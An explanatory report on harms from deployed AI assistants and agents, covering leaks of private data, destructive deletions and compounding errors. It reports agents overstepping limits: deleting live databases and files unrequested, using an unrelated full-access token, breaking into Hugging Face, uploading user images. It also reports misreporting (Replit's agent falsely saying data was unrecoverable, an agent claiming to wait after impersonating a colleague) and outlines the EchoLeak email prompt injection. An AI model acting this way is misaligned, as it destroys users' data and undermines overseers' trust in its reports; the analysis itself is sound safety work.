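Asking a person to review AI advice is only useful if that person can tell good advice from bad. Let *a* be the share of cases in which the AI is right, *r* the share of its wrong answers that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of its right answers that the reviewer wrongly rejects. Review improves accuracy if

(1 − a) × r > a × f

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI's advice was correct in 75% of trials. Participants overrode 39% of the wrong advice, which corrected an error in 9.7% of all trials, and 28% of the right advice, which introduced an error in 20.8%. They ended up correct about 64% of the time, compared with 75% if they had accepted all the advice. At those override rates, review raises accuracy only if the AI is right less than about 58% of the time. Richer displays of the AI's reasoning made participants accept more of both the right and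 the wrong advice, without helping them tell the two apart.

Review can still be worthwhile for companies, because the two kinds of mistake rarely do equal harm. If Meta's employee had rejected good advice, the result might have been an hour's delay. With the same figures, review is worthwhile whenever acting on wrong advice does more than about 2.1 times as much harm as rejecting right advice (0.208 ÷ 0.097), before counting the reviewer's time. Acting on wrong advice about who can read user data almost certainly does that much harm. The same trade-off applies when people approve an agent's actions.

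Reviewers do much better when they have a reliable source to check against. A lawyer who looks up a citation in a court's records will almost never conclude that a real case is fake, so *f* is close to zero and the check improves the brief however good the model is. A radiologist reading a mammogram has no such source at the time of the decision. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to an AI system as its output becomes harder to verify, and that explanations do not reliably help and sometimes increase trust in wrong answers.

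Another option is to hide the AI's answer from the reviewer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) studied 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. It found that showing people the model's two best answers raised their accuracy by 17 percentage points when the model was right, with no significant gain when it was wrong. People who instead worked through smaller parts of the question, without seeing the model's answers, showed no sign of over-reliance. But they did 25 points worse than the first group on the questions the model had got right, which is a large loss if the model is usually correct.

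Errors that are easy to check for can still get through if nobody checks, as happened in the Delaware case *Leiske v. Kidd*. In January 2026 the plaintiffs filed a brief containing what the Court of Chancery called "fictitious citations, fabricated quotations, and hallucinated legal propositions" (*Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, 2026). The lawyer who signed it chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, according to Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*. The firm required an experienced lawyer to review AI output and had trained more than 200 employees. He left the citations to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, and didn't look up the cases himself before filing. When the other side pointed out the errors, he submitted a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. The judge ordered him to pay $2,500 but did not require him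 to take an AI ethics course, because he had already taken several and helped run the firm's own.

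## Exposure of sensitive data

An assistant can do harm by giving true information to the wrong person, such as telling a clerk what his manager earns. Fact-checking won't catch this.

Sensitive data leaks from AI systems in several ways that have little in common technically. In Meta's Sev 1 incident, a person exposed data by following an agent's bad advice. Other leaks have come from out-of-date copies, a confusing share button, badly written code, and agents that uploaded files while working on something else.

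### Copies that outlive permission

GitHub is a website where programmers keep their code in project folders called repositories, which owners can make public or private. In August 2024 Lasso, an Israeli security company, looked into a claim on LinkedIn that ChatGPT was exposing private repositories. ChatGPT only produced invented content based on a repository's name, and its output acknowledged this. But when Lasso asked Microsoft's Copilot about one of Lasso's own private repositories, Copilot returned the real contents.

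Lasso had briefly made that repository public by mistake. While it was public, Microsoft's search engine, Bing, saved a copy, and Copilot apparently still read from that copy after GitHub had begun to show everyone else an error page.

Lasso then measured the scale of the problem in *Wayback Copilot* (2025). It listed organisations' repositories that had been public at some point in 2024, tried to open each one, and searched Bing for saved copies of those that were no longer public. It found copies of 20,580 repositories from 16,290 organisations. The copies contained more than 300 working credentials or similar secrets, such as access keys for cloud services.

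TechCrunch's *Thousands of exposed GitHub repositories, now private, can still be accessed* (2025) reported that Copilot could reach data from all of these repositories. That may be true, since Copilot seemed to draw on the same copies as Bing, but the count comes from Bing, and Lasso demonstrated retrieval through Copilot on only a few repositories. The total also doesn't measure how sensitive the data was. It counts a repository that was deliberately public for years before its owner deleted it the same as one exposed by accident for an hour. Even if each of the 300 secrets came from a different repository, only about 1.5% of the repositories contained one.

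Lasso reported the issue to Microsoft in November 2024. Microsoft rated it "low severity" and called the caching acceptable. The caching made the pages easier to find, because anybody could ask Copilot for them and few people would have known where to find another copy. Microsoft's view still has some merit, since anyone could have copied the pages while they were public.

Microsoft removed the links to Bing's saved copies in December, so people could no longer open them, but Copilot could still retrieve them. In January 2025, Lasso used Copilot to retrieve code from a repository that GitHub no longer displayed. The code was for bypassing the safeguards on Microsoft's AI services, and Microsoft was suing the group behind it.

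The same thing can happen inside a company without a search engine. Workplace assistants often search an index, a prepared copy of the company's documents, because searching the originals would be too slow. Suppose the index updates every Sunday, and on Monday the personnel department restricts access to a salary file. Unless the assistant checks permissions again when someone asks a question, it can reveal those salaries for another six days.

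### Conversations that users published themselves

In April 2025, Meta launched an app for its assistant, Meta AI, with a public feed called Discover where people could share their conversations. In June, the BBC and other news outlets reported that some users seemed not to realise their posts were public. Posts included medical questions, home addresses and details of legal disputes, and appeared next to the users' usernames.

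Meta had said that conversations stayed private unless users chose to post them. This was accurate, since a user had to press a share button and then a second button to post. After the reports, Meta added a clearer warning that everyone could see what users posted.

The software did not malfunction, since it published a conversation only when the user told it to, which took two button presses. But it failed in its purpose if people published their medical history without meaning to. It is hard to say how many posts were accidents, because some people knowingly post embarrassing things. Meta could have estimated this by asking a sample of users, a day after they posted, who they thought could see the conversation.

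### Faulty access checks in generated code

Lovable is a Swedish company whose product builds a web application from a description in ordinary language. Many of its users cannot read the code it produces. The applications typically store their data in a database hosted by a separate company, and a visitor's browser sends requests directly to that database. Only a set of access rules, which define who may read which rows, keeps strangers from reading everything.

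In 2025 Matt Palmer, who worked for Lovable's competitor Replit, scanned 1,645 applications built with Lovable. In 170 of them (about 10%), missing or weak access rules let strangers read names, email addresses and, in some cases, financial information.

In February 2026, The Register reported that Taimur Khan, a software entrepreneur, had examined an application for writing exam questions and viewing grades. The model that wrote the code had inverted the access check, so it blocked people who had logged in and admitted people who had not. The application exposed 18,697 user records, many belonging to students and teachers.

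A missing check is harder to notice than an inverted one, which locks out legitimate users who may complain. When the check is missing, the application still shows each user the correct page, so its owner can test every button and find nothing wrong. To detect the fault, someone has to send the database a request that the application would never send, and a person who chose Lovable to avoid programming is unlikely to think of that.

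Lovable offers a security scan before publication and leaves the owner to act on the results. This is reasonable for professional programmers, but less so for customers who may not understand the warnings. Human programmers have made the same mistakes for decades, and Palmer's scan did not include applications written by people, so it doesn't show whether generated code is worse. Generated code may still increase the number of leaks, because many more people can now publish a database.

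The model that wrote the code never had access to any student's record. It may have worked only with an empty database, and the leak began only when people added data to it.

### Images that agents uploaded

On 25 September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents in its research environment had sent training and test data to other companies' services. The data included images that people had given to ChatGPT. *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI identified 53 instances of agents posting such images to image-hosting sites under unlisted links.

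These were research agents, so the people whose images they posted had never asked them to do anything. *OpenAI-Agenten stellten Nutzerbilder ins Netz* (Cornelißen, 2026) summarises OpenAI's account, in which the agents transmitted the data while using outside services and the company accepts that this was not an appropriate use of the data. This could happen without hostile intent. If an online tool accepts only web addresses, for example, an agent using it to process an image has to upload the image somewhere first.

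The number of people affected is uncertain. The Brussels Times' *OpenAI admits to posting ChatGPT users' photos online* (2026) notes that 53 cases could mean 53 images or 53 users with several images each. According to Sina Finance's translation of OpenAI's statement (2026), the great majority of the data the agents sent out did not come from ordinary users.

It is also unclear how sensitive the images were. Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz (2026), in *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity*, report that OpenAI declined to say whether they showed real people. The company removes metadata, names and contact details from users' data before training, but three people familiar with its practices told the reporters that this process may miss some identifying information. A photograph can also identify someone by their face or by a letter on the table.

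OpenAI said it could no longer link the data to the original users, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says its AI agents posted user images online in error* (2026). This protects users from strangers who find their images, but presumably also means that OpenAI can't tell those users their images were online.

Geo News says the affected users had authorised OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, whereas Mills says their data was eligible because they had not opted out. A user who never opened the settings menu would not have opted out, but would probably be surprised to hear that they had authorised this use. OpenAI excludes business customers' data from training by default, so this exposure should not affect them unless an administrator has opted in. Conrad Stosz, a researcher at the nonprofit Transluce, told Mills that a company's own agent could plausibly leak sensitive information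 in a similar way while carrying out an employee's instruction.

The agents posted the images before OpenAI tightened the security of its research environment in August, so the images had been online for at least several weeks when the company disclosed the leak. OpenAI would not give the dates. At the time of the disclosure, the hosting companies had removed most of the images, but not all. OpenAI found the leak while reviewing its agents' past activity. It began the review after some of the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software, and expects it to take months.

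### A weakness with no known victim

In all these cases, data became visible to outsiders without anyone attacking the AI system. Attackers can also exploit an assistant's access to private data. An assistant that summarises a person's email has to read messages from strangers, and a language model cannot reliably distinguish text it should summarise from instructions it should follow. If a stranger hides instructions in a message, an assistant with access to the person's private files may follow them.

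The data can then leak through something as ordinary as a web address. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that opening a link sends the full address to the website, and that websites commonly log those addresses. If an address contains private information, an assistant may disclose it just by loading a page or an image, without sending a message that the user would notice.

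The best-known example is EchoLeak, an attack that security researchers published in June 2025. They showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a company's email and documents, send out private data. The attack could work without the recipient clicking on anything, if Copilot retrieved the email while handling a later, unrelated request. Microsoft fixed the weakness and said it had affected no customers.

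*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 487 publicly reported events, counts harm as realised only if a real party suffered a real consequence, even when researchers have shown that an attack works on a live product. It therefore classifies EchoLeak as demonstrated rather than realised. Of the 285 records that came from researchers' demonstrations or from reports of weaknesses to vendors, only five involved realised harm.

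Microsoft rated EchoLeak critical and the Copilot cache low severity, although strangers could actually retrieve private repositories from the cache. The ratings make more sense as judgements of what could have happened, because EchoLeak could in principle have reached any document that a company's Copilot could read, whereas the cache contained only material that had once been public. They are not measures of how much harm AI systems have done. Victims may also not notice a theft of this kind, so the absence of documented harm is weaker evidence that no harm occurred for a leak than for a deleted database.

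### How bad a leak is

The severity of a leak depends mostly on how many records it exposes, how sensitive they are, who can see them, and for how long. One leak can be worse than another on some of these factors and milder on others. This could be true of two hypothetical leaks, one in which a shop publishes an AI-built website with a missing access rule, and another in which an employer's assistant mistakenly indexes a folder of sick notes and uses them to answer questions about absences.

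| | Shop | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| Records | 200,000 customers | 12 employees |
| Sensitivity | Email addresses and order dates | Medical diagnoses |
| Audience | Anyone who finds the database | 300 colleagues |
| Length of exposure | 3 hours | 6 weeks |

Most people would probably rather be one of the shop's customers than one of the employer's twelve employees. Yet a simple measure of severity, the number of records multiplied by the number of days, makes the shop's leak look about fifty times worse, at 25,000 record-days compared with 504 for the employer's.

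Part of the reason is that a diagnosis is more sensitive than an email address. An email address is already on many lists, while the employee may have told nobody at work about a diagnosis of depression or HIV. Sensitivity also depends on where the data comes from. Exposing the same list of email addresses would be far more damaging if it came from an addiction clinic instead of the shop, because being on the list would reveal a diagnosis.

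The severity of a leak depends on who can see the data as well as how many people can. Almost anyone in the world could have opened the shop's database, but most people have no interest in it. The 300 colleagues know the twelve employees, and a few of those colleagues decide on promotions. A leak to one person can be the worst kind if that person is a manager or a violent former partner.

Length of exposure matters mainly because it gives people time to make copies. Suppose that strangers find and copy an open database at random, at an average rate of λ times a day. The chance that at least one of them has copied it after *t* days is

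P = 1 − e^(−λt)

If λ is 0.1, or once every ten days on average, the risk over the shop's three hours is about 1.2%. Over six weeks, it would be about 98.5%. Closing the database helps much less after the first copy, because the owner does not control the copy. The constant rate is a simplification, because automated systems search the internet continuously and may find some pages within minutes, as Bing apparently did with Lasso's repository.

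This is also why companies can rarely undo a disclosure. They can delete the original and ask others to delete their copies, as OpenAI did with the image hosts, but they cannot confirm that nobody else kept one. They can sometimes make the leaked information useless. Lasso advised the organisations it contacted to revoke any exposed keys, which works because a key is useful only while a system accepts it. A bank can likewise replace a leaked card number. This is not possible for information that cannot be changed, such as an employee's diagnosis or face.

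In both invented leaks, the company should first find out whether anyone viewed the exposed data. If the shop's server logs show no unusual requests during the three hours, its 200,000 customers have probably lost nothing. The employer could search the assistant's history for questions about absences. If a manager asked about one of the twelve in the third week and then passed that person over for promotion, the harm from that answer may outweigh everything else in the table.

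### Whether agents keep confidences

These cases don't show how often an agent with ordinary access to a company's files reveals information it shouldn't. Researchers measure this with invented companies and secrets, but they first have to decide what counts as a leak. Many use the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's idea of contextual integrity, which holds that whether a disclosure is appropriate depends on whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what terms the sender obtained it. For example, a nurse may give a patient's test results to the patient's doctor, but not to the patient's employer.

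Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, published a test called CRMArena-Pro in 2025. Its researchers filled a working copy of such software with fictional customers and gave agents 19 kinds of sales and service tasks. They also had simulated users ask for information an agent should withhold, such as another customer's personal details or the company's internal figures. Without special instructions, the agents almost never refused. Telling them to protect confidential information made them refuse more often, but in many cases it also made them worse at their ordinary work.

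The models in that test are now well over a year old, so its scores are mainly of historical interest. MAGPIE, which Juneja and colleagues published in October 2025, tested somewhat newer models. In each of its 200 tasks, several agents have to reach an agreement, and each agent holds private information relevant to the outcome. Even when explicitly instructed not to reveal this information, GPT-5 leaked up to 35% of it and Gemini 2.5 Pro up to 51%. Stronger models have since replaced both.

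The tasks were designed to make private information useful, which encourages disclosure, and most office requests involve no secrets, so these percentages don't estimate how often an agent would leak in an office. But an agent that handles thousands of requests a week will get some that involve secrets, and the people who ask won't always know that they shouldn't have received the answer.

A low leak rate can be misleading, because an agent that refuses every request leaks nothing. One way to avoid this problem is to test requests in pairs. For example, a payroll officer asks for an employee's salary, and then a colleague with no reason to know it asks in the same words. The agent passes only if it answers the first request and refuses the second. An agent that always answers or always refuses gets half of the individual requests right but fails every pair.

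A company can avoid some of these judgements by letting an assistant search only the files that the person asking could open, which is close to what Lasso recommends. The assistant then could not find the answer to the colleague's question about salaries. This restriction does not help when the agent writes to somebody else. An agent drafting a reply to a supplier for the finance director is allowed to read everything the director can, including the highest price the company is willing to pay.

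## Destructive and unauthorised actions in automated work

An agent with permission to change a company's files can destroy them even when no attacker is involved. In most known cases, someone gave the agent a small technical job and it deleted something important while doing it. The best-documented case happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, a small software company whose founder and hosting provider both published detailed accounts.

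### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. It kept its data on servers run by the hosting company Railway. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, was using the code editor Cursor with an agent built on Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model. The steps below combine Crane's account (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*) with Railway's reply (Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*).

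1. The agent was working on a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the software where developers test changes before customers use them.
2. It ran into a credential mismatch, which means that a key or password was not the one the system expected.
3. It set out to fix this by deleting a volume, a block of storage on Railway's servers. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
4. To do so it needed an API token, a string of characters that proves to Railway that a command comes from an authorised customer. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, but it gave full access to the account.
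5. The agent sent Railway a single request to delete the volume. Railway's software carried it out immediately, without asking for confirmation.
6. The volume held the live database, and its backups disappeared along with it. The most recent copy Crane could find was three months old.

Crane said the deletion took nine seconds. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates it to Friday 24 April. This matches Crane's post, published on Saturday 25 April, which said the deletion had happened the previous afternoon.

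The length of the complete outage is less clear, but it was under 30 hours. *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, gives 30 hours, but in Crane's post that is the time that had passed since the deletion without Railway being able to tell him whether it could recover the data. By then he had restored the three-month-old copy, and his customers were working again, with large gaps in their records that lasted about two days.

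Crane announced on Sunday 26 April that Railway had recovered the data. Railway keeps separate "disaster backups" at another site, and Abdelwahab says the customer has all its data back. PC Gamer's *Here we go again* (2026) describes the recovered copy as a more recent backup, so entries from just before the deletion may be missing, but neither company has mentioned any. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that his team restored the data 30 minutes after connecting with Crane (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). Crane had alerted Cooper publicly within ten minutes of the deletion, so nearly all of the two-day wait came before the half-hour restoration.

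The OECD's AI-written entry mentions "significant data loss" but not the recovery. The recovery did not undo all the harm. On the Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of them, and Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

### What would have changed the outcome

The task was harmless and involved only the test copy of the system. But the computer the agent ran on also held a key to the live system, so the agent could reach that too. On a separate machine without the key, the agent could have done nothing worse than break the test copy.

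The agent could have prevented the loss most easily by stopping to report the credential mismatch, which would have delayed Crane by a few minutes. Some of its instructions supported stopping, including a rule against "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked for them. Git tracks versions of code, so the rule did not literally cover a request to delete storage at a hosting company, but a human programmer would probably have understood its purpose. Cursor also advertises safeguards that can stop destructive commands, but Crane does not say whether he had set Cursor to ask him before running commands.

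In a later reply quoted by PC Gamer, Crane accepted that keeping a production key on the computer was PocketOS's own mistake. He and Railway disagree about whether he could have made a safer token. Crane writes that every Railway token is effectively all-powerful. Abdelwahab replies that customers can limit a token to a single workspace, project or environment, though he admits that the page's design led people towards the broadest kind.

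Railway's narrower tokens restrict *where* a command can take effect, whereas Crane also wanted to restrict *what* it can do, so that a token for managing domains could not delete storage. Abdelwahab describes such permissions only for outside applications that connect to a customer's account. A token limited to staging would have prevented the loss, but one limited to the live environment might not have, and a company that needs to manage its customers' domains may well need a live token.

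The next safeguard is a delay before deletion, which Railway already had on its website. A person who deleted a volume there had 48 hours to change their mind, but the older route that the agent used deleted the volume immediately. Crane noticed the loss within minutes, so the same delay would have limited the incident to a short interruption. Railway has since added the delay to that route.

Crane also wants a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a text message to the owner. Abdelwahab points out that companies' automated scripts rely on Railway carrying out requests immediately. A required confirmation could break those scripts, while a delay before the data is permanently deleted requires little more than storing it for two days.

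Finally, a nightly copy with a different company would have limited the loss to a day's bookings, whatever the agent did. Crane complains that Railway stored its ordinary backups in the same volume as the data and buried this fact in its documentation, which says that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Abdelwahab says that the deletion only made the backups look unavailable. This made little difference to Crane on the Friday evening, because he did not know how to reach them. If Railway's staff had told him that evening about the off-site copies, his customers might have had their records back before the Saturday rush.

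### Replit, Kiro and Antigravity

Three earlier incidents resemble this one, but the agents went wrong in different ways.

In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's agent, which writes and runs programs for users. He had told the agent in conversation to make no more changes, but no software enforced this freeze. The agent ran a command that wiped the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he tried and succeeded. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable, and the company began to separate customers' test databases from their live ones automatically.

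The second incident took place inside Amazon in December 2025. The Financial Times reported two months later, citing Amazon employees, that engineers had let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a system, and that Kiro had chosen to delete and recreate the environment. A disruption of about 13 hours followed at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Kiro had an engineer's elevated access, so it did not need the approval from a second person that such a change would normally require.

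Amazon published a rebuttal blaming user error. It said misconfigured access controls had given the engineer broader permissions than expected, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It added that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, and that the disruption affected only a tool for reviewing cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions. The two accounts are largely compatible, since the newspaper described what the agent did and Amazon explained why nothing stopped it. Amazon later introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems, which suggests that it considered the permissions a weakness.

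The third case involved Antigravity, Google's programming tool. In late 2025, a photographer building a small application asked its agent to clear a cache of temporary files. The agent's command targeted the top level of his D: drive instead of the project's folder and erased the whole partition. The files did not go to the recycle bin, and he said that recovery software could not restore most of them. He had been using a mode in which the agent runs commands without asking first. This account is based on his own posts and screenshots. Google said it was investigating.

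An agent that always asked before an unrequested deletion would have protected PocketOS but not the photographer, who had asked for a deletion that the agent then applied to the wrong place. At Replit, the user had ruled out changes in advance. Asking before every deletion would cover all three cases but would cause many more interruptions.

### Newer models

Stronger models have not ended these incidents. In July 2026 a developer gave Claude Opus 5 direct access to the live database of a personal website and let it run commands by itself. The agent used a tool that compares versions of a database's structure. The tool needs a "shadow database", a scratch copy that it empties, but the agent gave it the address of the live database, so the tool emptied that instead. This account comes from the developer's Reddit post, as retold on a Russian security news site in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват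 я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026).

The tool emptied all 22 tables, including users and reviews, then rebuilt the structure from outdated instructions that left out two of the tables. The developer recovered much of the content from backups and other sources. The command the agent used has "diff" in its name, which programmers associate with harmless comparison, and the agent never issued an explicit command to delete anything. A rule that an agent must ask before running destructive commands works only if the agent, or the software around it, can recognise them.

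The same month, OpenAI confirmed that its GPT-5.6 model had deleted users' files without authorisation, and called these rare deletions good-faith mistakes (Jucan, 2026, *OpenAI admite că noul său model mai șterge din greșeală fișierele utilizatorilor*). *Будьте обрежені* (24 Канал, 2026), a Ukrainian report, adds that the agent had emptied home directories, which hold users' personal files, when it had full access to the computer. OpenAI was preparing a fix and advised users to restrict the agent's permissions in the meantime.

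The most solid case from the autumn is a first-hand account by a named victim, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago. He asked Claude to renumber the pages in an old set of lecture notes and went to lunch. When he came back, his current syllabus and a year of notes on constitutional law were gone. Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, dates the incident to 4 November. Baude recovered everything because Dropbox, which stored his files, keeps earlier versions, as Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* also reports. Nobody has disclosed which Claude model he used or how it reached his files, so we can't tell from this case whether the newest models still make this mistake.

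A more dramatic story from September has weaker support. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, deleted 48,218 of a developer's files in 103 seconds, although the developer had told it to work only on a copy. According to Cross, the cause was a Windows directory junction, a folder that points to another folder. If a copy contains a junction to the original, a command that empties the copy can also empty the original. That is technically plausible, but the only evidence is a Reddit post that no longer exists.

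A Swedish production company lost the finished edit of a season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality show, weeks before its premiere, and in October accounts differed on whether an AI agent was responsible. *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the newspaper Aftonbladet's sources blamed an agent that the company had let onto its server. Mia Lindqvist, programme director at the broadcaster TV4, said that no agent had acted independently and blamed human error and a backup that did not work. The company still has the raw footage but must edit the season again. A working backup would have made the loss minor whether a person or an agent deleted the files.

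None of this shows whether such deletions are becoming more or less common per task, because nobody has published the number of tasks. People also give agents far more work than they did in 2025, so the number of incidents could rise even if each new model makes fewer mistakes per task.

### Why a confession is weak evidence

When Crane asked the agent for its reasons, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had broken every principle it had been given. Baude's agent wrote that he was right to be angry and blamed its own carelessness. Headlines called such replies confessions, and PC Gamer concluded that the agent at PocketOS had knowingly gone against its guidelines.

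When an agent that has deleted data apologises and lists the rules it broke, its reply shows that the model could match the rules to the event afterwards, but not whether the rules had any influence when it wrote the command. When a user asks why the deletion happened, the model receives the conversation so far, including its instructions, the commands it ran, the results and the user's complaint, and generates a reply that fits all of this. An apology that goes through the broken rules is therefore likely whatever caused the deletion. PocketOS's agent opened its reply with an expletive-laden order never to guess, which seems to come from the rules it was working under.

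Experiments have found that models can give wrong explanations of how they reached an answer. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models sample questions in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often, even when it was wrong, and their explanations didn't mention the pattern. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers traced the calculations inside one of its models as it added 36 and 59. One part estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had reached 95, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in school. Newer models may describe themselves more accurately, but showing this would take similar tests.

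Parts of the PocketOS reply are still useful, because other evidence can confirm them. Cursor's record of the session should show whether the agent opened Railway's documentation, and Crane knows that he never asked for a deletion. But there may be no outside evidence for the most interesting claim, that the agent had assumed the volume belonged only to staging. Clearer labels on the volumes might have prevented the loss if that claim is true, but they would have done little if the agent never considered which environment it was deleting from. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advises some scepticism about the details because the chatbot reported some of them itself.

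An agent's statements about the state of a system also need checking. Replit's agent wrongly told Lemkin that his data could not be restored, and he would have lost it for good if he had believed the agent. The Opus 5 agent stopped when it noticed the damage, although Abdelwahab writes that agents tend to keep going after a mistake. It correctly told the developer that it had destroyed the database, which the developer could confirm by looking at the tables.

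A better way to find the cause would be to rebuild PocketOS's staging environment with invented data, give the agent the same task and the same mismatch a few hundred times, and count how often it deletes a volume. Repeating the test with clearer labels, or with a rule that mentions storage as well as Git, would show whether either change makes deletions less frequent. These tests would show how the model tends to behave, but the cause of the deletion on 24 April might remain uncertain.

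### The model or the access

These incidents can be read as failures of the model or of the people who gave it access that no such system should have. The companies involved have an interest in which reading is accepted. Cooper called the PocketOS agent a "rogue customer AI". Amazon, which makes Kiro, blamed an engineer's permissions. Crane put most of the fault on Cursor and Railway. When Tom's Hardware published *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026), it had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

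The first reading is right about how the incident began. The agent met a minor obstacle, searched unrelated files for a key, and used it to delete something nobody had mentioned. If an employee did this, the employer would not accept a carelessly stored key as a full excuse. Models differ in how often they do such things. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which pushed ahead on tasks without asking for permission and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe (Pearl, 2026, *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*). Given the same access, it would presumably have caused more incidents than a model that asked. It was also worse in this respect than OpenAI's earlier work, so newer models are not necessarily safer.

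The second reading is right about how much damage the mistake did. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent makes a seriously wrong deletion once in 100,000 tasks, and that a company gives it 50,000 tasks a year. If the tasks are independent, the chance of at least one such deletion that year is about 39%. With a model that makes the mistake a tenth as often, the chance falls to about 5%, but the company might respond by giving the agent ten times as much work, which would bring it back to 39%. A 48-hour delay doesn't change the chance of a wrong deletion, but it turns the loss of a database into an interruption, provided that someone notices in time. The delay works for any model, and also for an employee who deletes the wrong volume by mistake.

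Crane argued that a better model was not the solution, because PocketOS had already used the best one available and given it explicit safety rules. That is a good argument against relying on the model alone, though it doesn't show that the choice of model is unimportant. In practice, customers have little choice but to start with what they control. PocketOS could not retrain Claude, but it could have deleted an old token from a laptop in a minute.

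Access limits help least when the job requires the dangerous permission. To renumber Baude's lecture notes, his agent needed permission to edit them, though not his syllabus. An agent that removes duplicate customer records needs permission to delete customer records, and an access token cannot restrict it to true duplicates, so it could delete the record of a son who has the same name as his father.

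## How errors accumulate and go unnoticed

An agent that cleans up a customer database may take hundreds of steps before anyone looks at the result, and each step is another chance to make a mistake. The simplest way to estimate the combined risk is to suppose that each step succeeds with probability *p*, whatever happened before it, and that one failed step ruins the task. A task of *n* steps then succeeds with probability

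P = pⁿ

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right would complete about 61% of 50-step tasks and 37% of 100-step tasks. Its success rate would fall below half at 69 steps. At 99.9% per step, it would complete about 90% of 100-step tasks, so a small improvement in per-step accuracy can greatly increase success on long tasks.

### Where the formula fails

*APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tested this formula by giving agents the segments of long workflows one at a time, and then in chains of up to 20. GPT-5.5 completed 94.9% of the separate segments, so the formula predicts that it would complete about 35% of the 20-segment chains, but it completed 72.7%. Some of the gap may come from the grading, because a chain does not have to pass every check that its segments face individually.

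Another likely reason is that agents correct some of their errors. If the 99% agent repairs half its mistakes, its success rate over 100 steps rises from 37% to 61%. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026), human annotators marked the first mistake, if any, in 2,518 agent runs. Agents still completed the task in 30.5% of the runs that contained a mistake. The rate was 72% in software engineering, where failing tests and error messages expose many mistakes, but 19% in computer-use tasks, which give less feedback.

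Errors also cluster. In the software engineering runs, 3.0% of steps that followed a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of steps that followed a wrong one. At those rates, about 4.8% of all steps are wrong. If these errors were spread at random, about 25% of runs of average length (28 steps) would contain no mistake. With clustering, about 43% would, because the same number of errors is concentrated in fewer runs.

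Errors probably cluster partly because a hard task makes every step more likely to fail. But a model's mistakes can also lead it to make more, which Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). They found that a model did better when it could see only its most recent work, and that asking models to check themselves did not fully solve the problem. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), the same experiments showed no such effect in models that reason before they answer.

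The formula also treats all steps as equally important. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was located. The agent renamed its chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Of its 98 actions, only the renaming and the message changed anything outside the agent.

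Researchers disagree about whether failure becomes more or less likely as a task goes on. The philosopher Toby Ord had suggested that the risk per unit of task length is constant, as the formula implies, but he concludes in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that it falls. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that the share of correct steps dropped from 58% in the first third of a run to 44% in the last third, which suggests that the risk rises.

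Both could be right if they measure different things. Suppose an agent gets 99.9% of steps right in easy tasks and 95% in hard ones, and half its tasks are of each kind. At the start, its average risk of failure is about 2.6% per step. After 50 steps, nearly all the hard tasks have failed, so the average risk among the remaining runs is only about 0.5% per step, even though the risk for each kind of task has not changed. About 51% of runs get that far, whereas raising the initial average success rate per step to the 50th power would give 27%.

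### Succeeding every time

A company also needs to know whether an agent that completes a task once would complete it again. The usual measure is pass^k, the chance that a system succeeds in all of *k* repeated trials of the same task, averaged over a set of tasks. *TRACE* (2026) contrasts it with pass@k, the chance of succeeding at least once in *k* trials. A programmer who can discard failed attempts may care mostly about pass@k, but an airline whose agent handles refunds should care about pass^k, because each customer usually gets only one attempt.

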